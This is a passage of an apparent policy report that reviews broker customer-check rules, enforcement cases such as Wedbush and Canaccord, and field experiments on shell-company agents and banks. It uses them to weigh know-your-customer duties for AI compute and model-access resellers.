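Many small brokers also share their work with a larger firm. The "introducing" broker finds the customers, opens their accounts and takes their orders. The "clearing" broker settles the trades, holds the cash and shares, and sends statements. FINRA Rule 4311 requires a written agreement that divides these jobs between the two firms, and customers must be told who does what. In the usual "fully disclosed" arrangement, the clearing broker has a separate account in each customer's name, although it may never speak to any of them.

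Under a 2008 FinCEN position, the clearing broker may leave the identity check to the introducing broker if that firm opens the accounts and takes the orders. Both firms must still watch for suspicious trades and report them. The introducing broker knows the customer, while the clearing broker can refuse to settle the customer's trades and can compare them with those of many other firms' customers.

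Under a fully disclosed compute contract, the reseller would verify the medical company and register it by name with the data centre, which would meter the company's 512 chips separately and could switch them off. For model access, the developer would issue a separate API key for each of the reseller's customers. Resellers that feared losing customers to the upstream provider might move to a provider that didn't ask for customers' names, unless the law required every provider to ask.

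### The Market Access Rule

An exchange accepts orders only from its members and certain other approved firms, and identifies each by a four-character code called a market participant identifier (Schulte Roth & Zabel, *US Securities Regulators Issue Guidance*, 2012). For years, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's code, an arrangement called sponsored access. In its "unfiltered" form, orders bypassed the broker's systems entirely. This appealed to fast traders because a broker's checks take time, but it meant the exchange received orders under the broker's name from people the broker might never have heard of. Sharing an API key similarly lets an AI provider receive requests under the key holder's name from people the key holder may not know.

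The SEC ended unfiltered access with Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010 and most of which took effect in July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* applies the rule both to brokers that trade on an exchange for themselves and to those that give customers access. The broker must have controls that stop an order before it reaches the exchange if the order is plainly an error, would exceed the customer's credit limit or would break certain trading rules. The broker may give access only to people and accounts it has approved beforehand. It must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify each year that it complies.

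The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with one exception for customers that are themselves registered brokers. The SEC (2014) set out the conditions for this exception in an enforcement order against Wedbush Securities. The broker providing access may assign specific regulatory controls to the other broker by written contract, after a thorough review, if the other broker can apply them more effectively because it has better access to the ultimate customer and its trading information. A written assurance from the other broker is not enough by itself. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule* describes the exception as limited to particular regulatory controls, so the broker cannot assign its duty to cap the customer's credit.

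Under the compute version, a data centre could assign customer checks to a reseller but would have to set the limits on chips and hours itself, and the reseller would have no technical means of changing them. A model developer would likewise run its own misuse filters on every request, and the reseller could add filters but not remove any. The SEC's exception covers only registered brokers, so a similar exception for resellers would again depend on someone supervising them.

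### Identifiers that follow a trader

If a trader splits an order evenly among ten brokers, each broker sees only a tenth of it. Under SEC Rule 13h-1, adopted in 2011, the SEC addresses this by assigning large traders an identification number. The rule applies to anyone whose trading in exchange-listed securities, across all brokers, reaches 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. These totals include every account over which a person directly or indirectly makes the investment decisions, so a trader cannot stay below the thresholds by opening accounts through subsidiaries.

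A large trader must file a form with the SEC listing its affiliates and brokers. The SEC issues an identification number, which the trader must give to every broker it uses. The brokers attach the number to the trader's orders in their records and supply those records to the SEC on request. If a broker knows, or has reason to know, that a customer is a large trader without a number, it must still track that customer.

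Anyone who rented more than a set amount of compute across all resellers would register once and give the same registration number to each reseller. An honest customer with 33 medium-sized contracts would then show up as one very large customer. The scheme would depend on that honesty, because no single reseller would see enough to suspect a customer that didn't register.

The Consolidated Audit Trail lets the SEC trace trades to customers without relying on traders to identify themselves. The SEC ordered it in 2012, two years after a sudden market crash that regulators took months to reconstruct from scattered records. Brokers and exchanges report every order in listed shares and options to one database, along with every change, cancellation and execution. Each customer has a code made from their taxpayer number. The broker's software scrambles the number in a way that is very hard to reverse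 and sends the result to a separate system, which scrambles it again. The same number always yields the same code, so the regulator can connect one person's trades at different brokers without any of the brokers learning about the others.

The SEC has since cut back the personal data behind the codes. The original plan called for Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, but in 2020 the SEC allowed the operators to leave these out and collect the year of birth instead. In February 2025 it dropped the requirement for names, addresses and birth years for most American individuals, because hackers might steal them. Regulators can still link a customer's trades, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name. The omnibus problem is worst in foreign banks' pooled accounts, where the audit trail's code identifies the bank but not its clients.

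A compute version would be attractive because it could add up a customer's use across resellers without a central list of names. Each reseller would report chip-hours under a scrambled company registration number, and a neutral body would total them. Anyone can register a new company and get a new number, so the system would also need codes for parent companies and owners. An equivalent for model access should cover only codes and volumes, because a central record of requests would contain the private questions of millions of people.

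### Access passed on to the client's clients

Under European law, a broker that gives a customer direct access to the market provides "direct electronic access", and a customer that passes this access on to its own customers engages in "sub-delegation". Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, sets the conditions for both.

A firm that provides clients with market access must run its own checks on every order before it reaches the market. The firm may use another company's software for this, but only the firm may set or change the limits, and it remains responsible if the checks fail. It must be able to block a client's orders and withdraw the client's access. Before accepting a client, it must review matters such as the client's ownership, trading strategies, internal controls and disciplinary history, and it must repeat this review periodically.

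For sub-delegation, the client must also have a process for checking its own customers that is at least equivalent to the provider's, and the provider must be able to tell each hidden customer's order flow apart from the rest. The provider does not have to know who those customers are.

This arrangement suits API resale rather well. The reseller would attach a fixed code to all of one customer's requests, so the developer could see that customer 417 was asking about toxins and block only that customer. If the matter was serious, the police could ask the reseller for the name. A data centre could similarly meter each of a GPU reseller's customers under a code. But the codes would not show that customer 417 at one reseller was also customer 82 at another. That would require something like the audit trail's common code. A dishonest reseller could also hand out new codes whenever the developer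 blocked the old ones.

### Pinnacle and Wedbush

Pinnacle Capital Markets was a small broker in North Carolina. More than 99 per cent of its customers were outside the United States, and many were foreign banks and brokers with omnibus accounts. The case against it relied on the 2003 guidance. The SEC's *In the Matter of Pinnacle Capital Markets LLC and Michael A. Paciorek* (2010) explains that Pinnacle gave the foreign firms' clients software to send orders straight to the exchanges. Because the foreign firms played no part in these trades, the clients were Pinnacle's own customers and it should have identified them.

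Pinnacle had a name and an occupation for some of these clients, who numbered about 3,000, but no verified information for most. Its checks on customers it did recognise were also poor. In a sample of 55 corporate accounts opened between 2003 and 2006, it had not verified 34, in some cases because nobody on the staff could read the language of the documents. Pinnacle had a thorough written identification procedure, which provided for financial statements and even site visits, but had not followed it.

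The SEC fined Pinnacle $25,000 and FINRA fined it $300,000, partly for failing to detect and report suspicious trading. The fines total a little over $100 per hidden client. According to FINRA, the clients mostly came from places with a high risk of money laundering. But Angotti (2010), in *2010 Mid-Atlantic Money Laundering Conference*, observed that sub-accounts also attracted day traders by letting them avoid the minimum balance and borrow more than the usual limit. Many users of unofficial AI resellers may similarly want a lower price more than secrecy.

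The lesson from Pinnacle for AI is that the contract should not settle who the customer is. If a reseller's clients control the machines or write the requests, calling the reseller the only customer is misleading.

From July 2011 to at least January 2013, Wedbush Securities provided sponsored access to about 50 trading firms, which together traded an average of 10 billion shares a month. Some of these firms had hundreds or thousands of traders. Wedbush checked the people who ran each firm but let the firm approve everyone else, including thousands of traders abroad whom the SEC called "essentially anonymous".

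The SEC order is mostly about assurances that proved unreliable. About 80 per cent of the sponsored customers used trading software that Wedbush did not control, and they could change the risk settings or switch them off. Shortly before the Market Access Rule took effect, Wedbush collected emails from many of the software companies stating, incorrectly, that Wedbush had exclusive control of the settings. In April 2011 an exchange told Wedbush that one customer was sending a type of order that the software company had said the customer couldn't send. Wedbush told the software company to close the route, but by November the customer had reopened it.

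Wedbush also tried to use the exception for broker customers. It signed standard agreements that did not specify which controls it was assigning and wrongly described the other broker as the firm assigning them. It did not investigate whether the other brokers knew the ultimate customers better than it did, or whether they were carrying out the controls. Some of the agreements left a firm to monitor its own trading.

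Exchanges sent Wedbush daily reports warning of possible wash trades, in which a trader buys from himself or from a partner to create a false impression of activity. Wedbush usually assumed that two traders in the same customer's account were independent of each other. A trader barred by one customer could come back with a new code through the same customer or another. Wedbush filed two suspicious-activity reports on this kind of trading during the whole period. In late 2011 its managers discussed the customer that had thousands of foreign traders, but they kept it until October 2012. Two of the managers received bonuses that depended partly on the division's profits.

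Wedbush admitted the violations, paid $2.44 million and had to hire an independent consultant. At 10 billion shares a month over 18 months, the payment comes to about 1.4 cents per thousand shares. The two managers settled without admitting anything and paid just over $85,000 combined, according to the SEC.

Much of this could happen in AI resale. An upstream provider might accept a reseller's yearly certificate that it screens customers, even though the reseller has switched off the screening to win business. A provider that earns a share of each sale has a reason not to look closely. The provider would need limits that the reseller can't change, and would have to test those limits itself. It would also need a way to recognise people it had already banned.

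### Oppenheimer and Canaccord

Gibraltar Global Securities, a broker in the Bahamas, opened an account with Oppenheimer in 2007, and Oppenheimer recorded it as Gibraltar's own trading account. The SEC's *In the Matter of Oppenheimer & Co. Inc* (2015) found that Gibraltar was selling penny stocks through it for clients, many of them Americans. Gibraltar was not registered as a broker in the United States, and it had given Oppenheimer a false tax form stating that all the income was its own.

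In the year to June 2009, the account sold about 7.6 billion shares in more than 90 companies for $14.68 million, an average of about a fifth of a cent per share. Oppenheimer already had evidence in its own files that Gibraltar was selling for clients. Some of the share certificates that Gibraltar deposited bore the words "for the benefit of" and a client's name, and some of Gibraltar's clients were also Oppenheimer's. In January 2009 an Oppenheimer analyst reviewed the account and concluded that more senior staff should look at it. At about the same time, Gibraltar's president told Oppenheimer employees that the shares belonged to clients.

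Oppenheimer had a sensible rule that a foreign firm could not trade for its clients through one account. Each client had to open a separate, disclosed account unless Oppenheimer granted an exemption. Gibraltar applied for an exemption, and Oppenheimer eventually refused. Even so, Gibraltar kept selling through its account for months after the January warnings, and Oppenheimer filed no suspicious-activity reports on the account.

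Oppenheimer agreed to pay $10 million to the SEC and another $10 million to FinCEN (SEC, 2015), and it admitted wrongdoing. These figures overstate what it paid over the Gibraltar account, because the settlement also covered another customer's illegal sales of 2.5 billion shares. According to NYU Law, the SEC's share consisted of a $5.08 million civil penalty, $4.17 million in returned profits and $0.75 million in interest.

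A relay service is in Gibraltar's position when it signs up with a model developer as an ordinary business user. The developer's record shows one company using the model for its own work, while the requests come from hundreds of people in different languages and time zones. A form on which the customer declares that it is not a reseller would help the developer close the account later, but somebody has to compare the declaration with the traffic to learn that it is false.

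The most recent large case involved Canaccord Genuity, a New York broker owned by a Canadian financial group. From 2018 to 2022 it was one of the five largest dealers in low-priced shares traded outside the exchanges, with nearly $70 billion of trades. FINRA had criticised its monitoring as early as 2013. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) describes surveillance reports that nobody read for months or years, and two compliance employees who falsified records to make it look as if they had read them. Canaccord failed to file at least 160 suspicious-activity reports.

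Canaccord's checks on customers were the same whatever the risk. Until late 2023 it rated risk by type of account rather than by customer. One foreign financial institution declared that all of its shares were bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper certificates, and the staff who opened its account did not recognise this as a warning sign. Canaccord also did not do the required research on a bank in the Bahamas whose account allowed it to trade for others. When Canaccord's trading compliance staff raised concerns about the bank in 2021, the firm put the account under "heightened supervision" but did not investigate further.

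Another customer, a partnership in the Cayman Islands, supplied a one-page certificate each year stating that it had an anti-money-laundering programme. Its declared assets rose from $28 million to more than $500 million in about two years, and Canaccord did not ask why. After a request from law enforcement in July 2020, Canaccord found press reports that linked the owner to investigations involving a Venezuelan under US sanctions. Compliance staff first recommended closing the account, but Canaccord kept it open. The account closed in 2021, after the clearing broker refused to settle its trades.

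The same thing happened with an asset manager organised in Wyoming. The clearing broker questioned its trading in early 2020. Canaccord decided to close the account in June, but changed its mind and asked the customer to trade something other than low-priced shares. The customer never did. The clearing broker stopped settling its trades in October. In the meantime the customer had manipulated the market, and the SEC later brought charges over it.

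FinCEN fined Canaccord Genuity LLC $80 million, which InvestmentNews' *Record $80M fine for Canaccord Genuity LLC should serve as ‘wake-up call’* (2026) reported as the largest penalty of its kind against a broker. The SEC imposed a parallel $20 million penalty, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and SEC Impose Historic Fine on Broker-Dealer for AML Violations*. FinCEN announced that Canaccord had admitted wilful violations, a term that in this area of law includes reckless disregard.

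This case gives some support to having two firms check the same customer. The clearing broker was further from the customers than Canaccord was, but it twice acted first. It could see the trades itself and refuse them without Canaccord's consent. The equivalent in compute is a data centre that can cut off a reseller's customer even when the reseller objects. But a data centre ordinarily can't read the customer's work the way a clearing broker can read the trades it settles.

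An omnibus account within one corporate group can fail in the same way. FINRA fined Pictet Overseas $610,000 over about $300 million of trades in low-priced shares, mostly in 2022. More than 70 per cent of these came through an omnibus account held by a foreign affiliate. Until February 2023, Pictet relied on daily reports that staff compiled by hand, which could not show patterns over time. It did not periodically review the foreign accounts. A model developer that sells through its own overseas subsidiary should therefore not assume that the subsidiary knows its customers.

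### The limits of enforcement cases

Regulators choose which cases to bring, so these firms are not a representative sample of brokers. Nobody can estimate from these cases how many omnibus accounts hide fraud, or how many would without the rules. Regulators have paid particular attention to foreign accounts and low-priced shares, so such cases are probably overrepresented. Similar failures in 2010, 2014, 2015 and 2026 could mean that penalties do not deter firms, or that examiners have become better at finding failures.

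All of these orders are settlements. Pinnacle and Pictet neither admitted nor denied the findings, while Wedbush, Oppenheimer and Canaccord made admissions. The parties negotiated the penalties, which vary with the size of the firm, its past warnings and the other charges in the same settlement. The gap between Pinnacle's $25,000 and Canaccord's $80 million is therefore little evidence of which kind of hidden customer is more dangerous.

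The orders are also better evidence of missing controls than of harm. When the SEC first brought its charges, Wedbush Securities said in its *Wedbush Statement Regarding the Securities and Exchange Commission Proceeding* (2014) that, to its knowledge, the trading had not caused losses to anyone else in the market. The SEC's order describes a Latvian trader who used access through two Wedbush customers in 2009 and 2010 for a scheme that involved breaking into other people's accounts, but that was before the period the charges cover. The order does not quantify the losses from the later trading.

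The cases also do not prove that learning the customers' names would have stopped the wrongdoing. Canaccord's file on the Wyoming company related to a real person, whom the SEC later barred from the penny-stock business. The account stayed open because Canaccord did not act on what it was told about the trading.

The evidence is hard to apply to AI mainly because of how these cases came to light. Exchanges saw suspicious orders, share prices jumped, investors lost money, and examiners from the SEC and FINRA could demand the records. Shares in one company Canaccord traded went from 42 cents to $50 in less than two months. A hidden customer who trains a model on rented chips does not move a public price, and no examiner visits the reseller, so a lack of similar cases in AI would not be evidence that resellers know their customers.

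## Experiments and statistics on whether customer checks work

To measure how often ordinary firms do their checks, which enforcement cases can't show, researchers have posed as customers and recorded the answers, or used industry-wide records to see what followed a change in the rules. Most of this work concerns company-formation agents, banks and financial advisers.

### Asking for an anonymous company

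A shell company has no business operations, but it can hold a bank account and own property, which makes it useful to anyone who wants to hide money. Agents called corporate service providers set up these companies for customers, sometimes within hours and for a few hundred dollars. Most buyers have lawful reasons. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) requires countries to ensure that the authorities can find out who owns and controls each company. In practice this depended on agents collecting proof of identity, because very few company registries held it.

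In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents who set up companies ask customers for identity documents. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, most of whom they had found through Google searches. Each email came from one of 21 invented consultants, who said he wanted a company to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents the agent would need. The researchers never bought a company.

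An agent counted as fully compliant only if it asked for a notarised or certified copy of an official photo identity document, usually a passport. Of the agents who replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, including 22 per cent who asked for none at all. One American agent asked only for the name of the new company.

Findley and colleagues also express the result as a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer must approach before one offers a company without requiring documents. It is 1 divided by the share of emails that produced such an offer. In the international sample the share was 8.4 per cent, so the count was 12. If replies were independent, a customer who sent 27 emails would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one offer. In tax havens the count was 25.2, and the customer would need 57 emails for the same chance, which is still only a day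 or two of work.

This weakness matters less when a customer wants 512 chips for three months, because fewer firms can supply them and each sale takes longer than an exchange of emails. Selling model access is more like selling shell companies, since a customer can open an account in minutes and try another seller if the first refuses.

The count for developed countries was only 7.8. This surprised the researchers, because governments had long blamed tax havens for corporate secrecy. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company. In a separate American sample of 1,722 agents, 41.5 per cent of those who replied required no documents, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Only ten American agents met the international standard.

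Many countries, including the United States, did not license these agents. Findley and colleagues note that several countries that did regulate them had near-perfect records, and take this as evidence that the duty works when it is enforced. American agents were then in much the same position as AI resellers are now, because international standards existed but the agents had no licence to lose and faced no inspections. Licensing was not randomly assigned, however, so other differences between countries may explain part of the gap. For example, tax havens had faced years of pressure from richer countries, and their agents may have been more used to asking foreigners for passports.

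### Risk signals, penalties and extra payment

The researchers randomly assigned versions of the email so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the ordinary version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the FATF rule, mentioned both the rule and the penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

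The table gives the international results as percentages of all emails sent.

| Version of the email | Emails | No documents needed | Some documents | Certified documents | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,118 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| FATF rule | 391 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
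| Rule and penalties | 383 | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Premium | 381 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

Under the international guidelines, agents should have asked the procurement consultant from Uzbekistan for more documents than the Norwegian customer. Instead, 15.2 per cent of agents asked the consultant for certified documents, compared with 18.9 per cent for the Norwegian. Findley and colleagues find this particularly worrying, but much of the difference comes from agents who did not reply. Among those who did, 33 per cent asked the consultant for certified documents and 34 per cent asked the Norwegian. This comparison is rough, since the wording of the inquiry affects who replies, but it suggests that agents treated the two customers alike.

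The terrorism version did make anonymous companies harder to get. A customer with that profile would have to approach 18.5 agents on average, compared with 11.5 for the ordinary customer. Again, agents reacted mainly by not replying.

Agents who ignored a suspicious email may have been screening out its sender. To test this, the researchers wrote again under a different name to the agents who had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. About 91 per cent of the international agents and 92 per cent of the American ones ignored that message too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Some of the rest seems to have been screening, because the share of emails without a reply was 13 points higher for the terrorism version than for the ordinary one.

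Neither telling agents about the FATF rule nor mentioning penalties had a clear effect on how many offered anonymous companies. But when the email named the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, as the enforcer, the share of emails to American agents that drew an offer without documents fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This is probably because the tax authority can pursue an American business, whereas the FATF sets standards for governments and has no power over an individual agent. An AI reseller might similarly take little notice of a voluntary code but more notice of a regulator that could cut off its supply of chips.

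Later publications from the same project report mixed results on whether mentioning international law affects firms' behavior. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, repeat that it had no significant effect. But Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, report that agents in tax havens did respond to it. Reminding firms of the rules may work best when they already expect enforcement.

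The offer of extra money cut the share asking for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent. Findley and colleagues call this fall precipitous, although it is about a quarter. The offer did not produce more anonymous companies either. The share of emails that led to one was lower, at 6.0 per cent, though the difference could be chance. Some agents seem to have asked for weaker proof because of the money, but not to have stopped asking for proof altogether.

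A cloud company could run the same test on its resellers, using invented customers who asked for 512 chips and gave different accounts of themselves. The number of resellers would limit what it could learn, because it would need about 950 enquiries in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall like the one from 8.7 to 5.4 per cent. It would also have to define a risky enquiry. International guidelines told company agents to watch for corrupt countries and large cash offers, but a request to train a biology model may come from a drug company or from someone dangerous.

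### The same test ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 approaches. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. Offers without documents rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of emails, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The average number of approaches needed to get an offer without documents therefore fell from about 11 to 10.

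They read this as a slight decline, if anything, but warn against giving it much weight because the pool of agents had changed. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent. If refusals count as successes, the share of emails that ended in a refusal or some request for documents hardly changed, falling from 30.4 to 29.2 per cent. Ten years of stricter rules had produced no visible improvement by either measure.

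The same paper uses a database of laws against financial secrecy in 61 countries and territories, which shows that the rules themselves had become stricter. By 2015 even the lowest-scoring had better laws than most of the highest-scoring had in 1990. Countries with higher scores in 2010 also tended to have more compliant agents, but the score accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in compliance. The most important exception was the United States, where agents complied much less than the laws would suggest.

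One explanation is the kind of reform that governments chose. Several set up public registers of beneficial owners that required a declaration but no proof. The British register accepted an owner called "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven". Findley and colleagues concede that their test could not detect any benefit from such registers, because it counted only requests for identity documents. They leave open whether the research design or the registers are at fault. The British example should still worry anyone who wants GPU resellers to collect statements of purpose without checking them.

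### Banks

Company agents in many countries worked without supervision, so their poor results may show only that unsupervised firms ignore their duties. Banks are a better test of customer checks, because regulators examine them in nearly every country. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. According to the replication data, they used a dozen companies to send over 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks. They randomly varied each company's risk, through its association with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and also varied the revenue it claimed.

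Banks' replies, offers of accounts and checks on ownership differed only marginally between risky and harmless companies. The summary that accompanies the data describes the banks as moderately responsive to risk, but also reports that the effects were small. Larger revenues made no difference.

The banks in the experiment did not relax their checks when a company claimed more business. This is somewhat reassuring, since regulators might expect a reseller to be more lenient with a large customer. But the company agents had weakened their demands when the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, which is a more direct incentive than stated revenue. Because it used emails from strangers, the experiment is also little evidence of how a firm would treat an existing client who brings in a fifth of its income, which is the situation in which brokers such as Canaccord went wrong.

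Findley and colleagues suggest that banks follow routines, or "organizational scripts", and apply much the same procedure to whoever writes in. Treating risky and safe customers alike is not necessarily a failure, since a bank that demanded full proof of ownership from everybody would do the same and be quite safe, if slow. The researchers' conclusion that the rules don't work therefore depends on how strict the common procedure is, as well as on how little it varies. The emails also don't test the further questions a bank can ask before it opens an account, or the monitoring it can do afterwards.

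Fixed rules may suit small compute sales better than risk assessments. A reseller with three employees is unlikely to judge risk better than an international bank, so a rule such as requiring certified company documents from everyone who rents more than 100 chips may be more reliable than an instruction to use judgement. But every honest customer above the limit would have to go through the full check, including those a careful official would have exempted.

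### What advisers did with what they knew

A suitability duty assumes that a seller who understands the customer will use that knowledge for the customer's benefit. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) tested this assumption by sending trained auditors to financial advisers as ordinary clients. Some auditors presented a portfolio that chased recent high returns, a habit that suits an adviser who earns money from trades and fees. Others held a lot of their employer's shares, or a diversified portfolio of low-fee index funds, which track the market.

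The advisers did not correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio. A lack of information cannot explain this advice, because the advisers had met the clients and seen their holdings.

Auditors see the advice as it is given, but they can't observe a relationship that lasts years. The result applies most directly to API resellers that choose a model for the customer. A reseller that earns a larger margin on one developer's model has a similar incentive to recommend it, and a customer questionnaire would not remove that incentive.

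### Misconduct records

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) studies how firms treat advisers who misbehave, using the public records of about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA from 2005 to 2015. It counts six of FINRA's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including regulatory offences and customer disputes resolved in the customer's favour.

About 7 per cent of advisers had a misconduct record. The typical settlement with a customer was $40,000, but a few very large ones raised the average to $550,000, and settlements cost the industry almost half a billion dollars a year in total. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues in the same firm, place and year. The working paper puts the share of offenders who repeat at one-quarter in its introduction and one-third in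 its abstract, and the version published in 2019 puts it at roughly one-third.

Firms did punish misconduct, and almost half the offenders had lost their jobs by the following year. But 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly 70 of every 100 offenders still worked in it. They tended to move to firms that already employed more offenders and were less likely to dismiss people for new misconduct. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms in effect specialise in misconduct and serve customers who know little about finance, while others use a clean reputation to attract better-informed customers. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

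These figures count only reported misconduct that was proved or settled, so the real rate is probably higher. They also don't distinguish firms that corrupt their staff from firms that hire already dishonest people. Firms whose executives had records of misconduct were more than twice as likely to see misconduct among their advisers, which fits either explanation.

The pattern of dismissal and rehiring could easily appear in the market for AI. Customers rejected by careful resellers will look for careless ones, where they will accumulate. FINRA's free public record of advisers did not prevent this among brokers, and investors who knew little about finance apparently did not check it. The people harmed by a misused model do not choose the reseller. Upstream providers, such as data centres and model developers, are better placed to use such a record because they have experts and can refuse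 to supply a reseller with a bad history.

### Stricter duties and weaker supervision

A regulator can respond to poor conduct by imposing a stricter duty, such as the fiduciary duty in the United States, which obliges an adviser to act in the client's interest. Opponents of extending this duty to brokers argue that it mainly raises firms' costs, which drives firms out and leaves small investors without advice. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) examines this argument with a model in which firms decide whether to enter the market and what quality of advice to give.

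In the model, a stricter duty can raise fixed costs, such as legal staff, which a firm pays however good its advice is. It can also make low-quality advice more expensive to provide. Higher fixed costs can simply reduce the number of firms, and only the second effect gives a firm a direct reason to advise better. The economists devised a way to tell the two apart and found that both matter in practice, so the opponents are right that some of the effect is overhead. In simulations, however, making the duty stricter than it is now kept improving the quality of advice.

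The simulations include rules that no one has tried, so their results depend on how well the model describes firms' behavior. They also concern the quality of advice, and a stricter duty may do less to reduce dishonesty. Egan and colleagues found much the same patterns of misconduct among advisers who already had a fiduciary duty.

The two kinds of cost would affect AI resellers differently. A licence fee or a mandatory compliance officer costs a GPU reseller the same whether it checks its customers well or badly, and would push out small resellers first. A penalty for ignoring evidence of a false customer makes careless selling more expensive and has little effect on careful firms.

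How well rules work also depends on who enforces them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act moved responsibility for mid-sized investment advisers, those managing between $25 million and $100 million, from the SEC to the states. Larger firms stayed with the SEC, which gave researchers a comparison group. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) found that client complaints against the mid-sized firms rose, relative to those against larger firms, by 30 to 40 per cent of the usual rate.

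The rise was larger where state regulators had fewer resources. It was also larger among advisers who had past complaints, worked further from the regulator, faced less competition or had more conflicts of interest.

More complaints need not mean more misconduct. In *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, Jonathan Reuter (2018) pointed out that a new regulator may differ in how often it detects real misconduct and how often it finds misconduct that did not happen. A state regulator might also give local investors more attention. *Who Should Regulate Financial Advisors?*, an earlier summary by Charoenwong and colleagues, reports that the rise in complaints was strongest in firms further from the state regulator. If better detection explained the rise, it should have been strongest in the nearest firms. This is a good reply, though it relies on a pattern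 among firms rather than direct observation of what advisers did.

Of all the studies of advisers, this one probably has the clearest lesson for compute. The firms' conduct seems to have worsened when a less well-equipped supervisor took over, even though their customers and products did not suddenly change. A customer-check rule for AI resellers could likewise work much worse if a small office enforced it from a distance than if a well-staffed one did. The size of the effect would not carry over, because complaints come from customers who have suffered a loss, and an AI reseller's customers seldom have reason to complain that it knows too little about them.

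### Reports, costs and seizures

Governments often judge anti-money-laundering rules by totals, such as the number of suspicious-activity reports, spending on compliance, or the amount of criminal money seized. American financial firms file millions of these reports a year. The number can rise because crime has increased, because firms have become better at noticing it, or because firms report anything doubtful to protect themselves. The total alone doesn't show which of these happened.

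Seizures have the same difficulty. Findley and colleagues object that totals of seized money give little idea of how many violations go unnoticed. A defender could reply that they also miss the crimes that the rules prevent. Suppose that criminals would launder $100 billion a year without any checks, and that checks deter $30 billion of this. If the police seize $1 billion of the remaining $70 billion, they have taken 1.4 per cent. A critic would call that a failure, although the checks prevented almost a third of the laundering. If the checks had deterred nothing, the share seized would be nearly the same, at 1 per cent. The share seized therefore can't show whether the rules work unless somebody can estimate how much money criminals would launder without them.

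Some of the harshest judgements come from officials of the FATF itself. Findley and colleagues quote Marcus Pleyer, then the FATF's president, complaining in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "tick-box" approach and did not look at the real risks. David Lewis, then its executive secretary, said in 2019 that "there's a 100% failure rate" on the measures expected of banks. Findley and colleagues also note that money-laundering scandals have touched every member of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks.

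The FATF persuaded nearly every country to adopt laws against money laundering, although many people in the 1990s had expected countries to compete for mobile money by weakening their rules. Tax havens eventually had stricter rules on paper than many of the richer countries that had pressed them to adopt such laws. Governments can evidently spread a common rule if they press hard enough, which bears on the objection that customer checks on compute would drive buyers to lax countries. The experiments suggest, however, that getting firms to follow the rule takes longer.

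The evidence on cost is thinner. Anti-money-laundering rules have created a large compliance industry, first in banking and then in other professions. But company agents in poor countries did at least as well at checking customers' identities as those in rich ones, from which Findley and colleagues conclude that asking for identity documents is not very expensive. That conclusion applies to collecting a passport copy at the start of a relationship, not to years of monitoring, which needs staff and software.

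For compute, a customer check adds a much larger percentage to the cost of a small sale than a large one. If checking a company took $500 of staff time, it would add about 0.02 per cent to the $2.2 million contract for 512 chips, but it would cost fifty times as much as a $10 purchase of model access. A rule that required the full check for both would burden almost only small customers.

Any authority that supervised AI resellers would soon have its own totals, such as customers refused or reports filed, but these would be as hard to interpret as the banks'. It could measure compliance more directly by sending test customers. If about a fifth of sellers asked for no documents, 300 test enquiries would be enough to estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points.

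## Attempts to require customer checks from compute sellers

The US government has been trying since 2021 to require companies that sell compute to check their customers. Its first approach, which led to a detailed proposal, was to apply the identity check from anti-money-laundering law to cloud companies. Its second approach uses export controls, which since November 2026 have made some data centres responsible for finding out who ultimately owns their customers.

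| Measure | What it asks of sellers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
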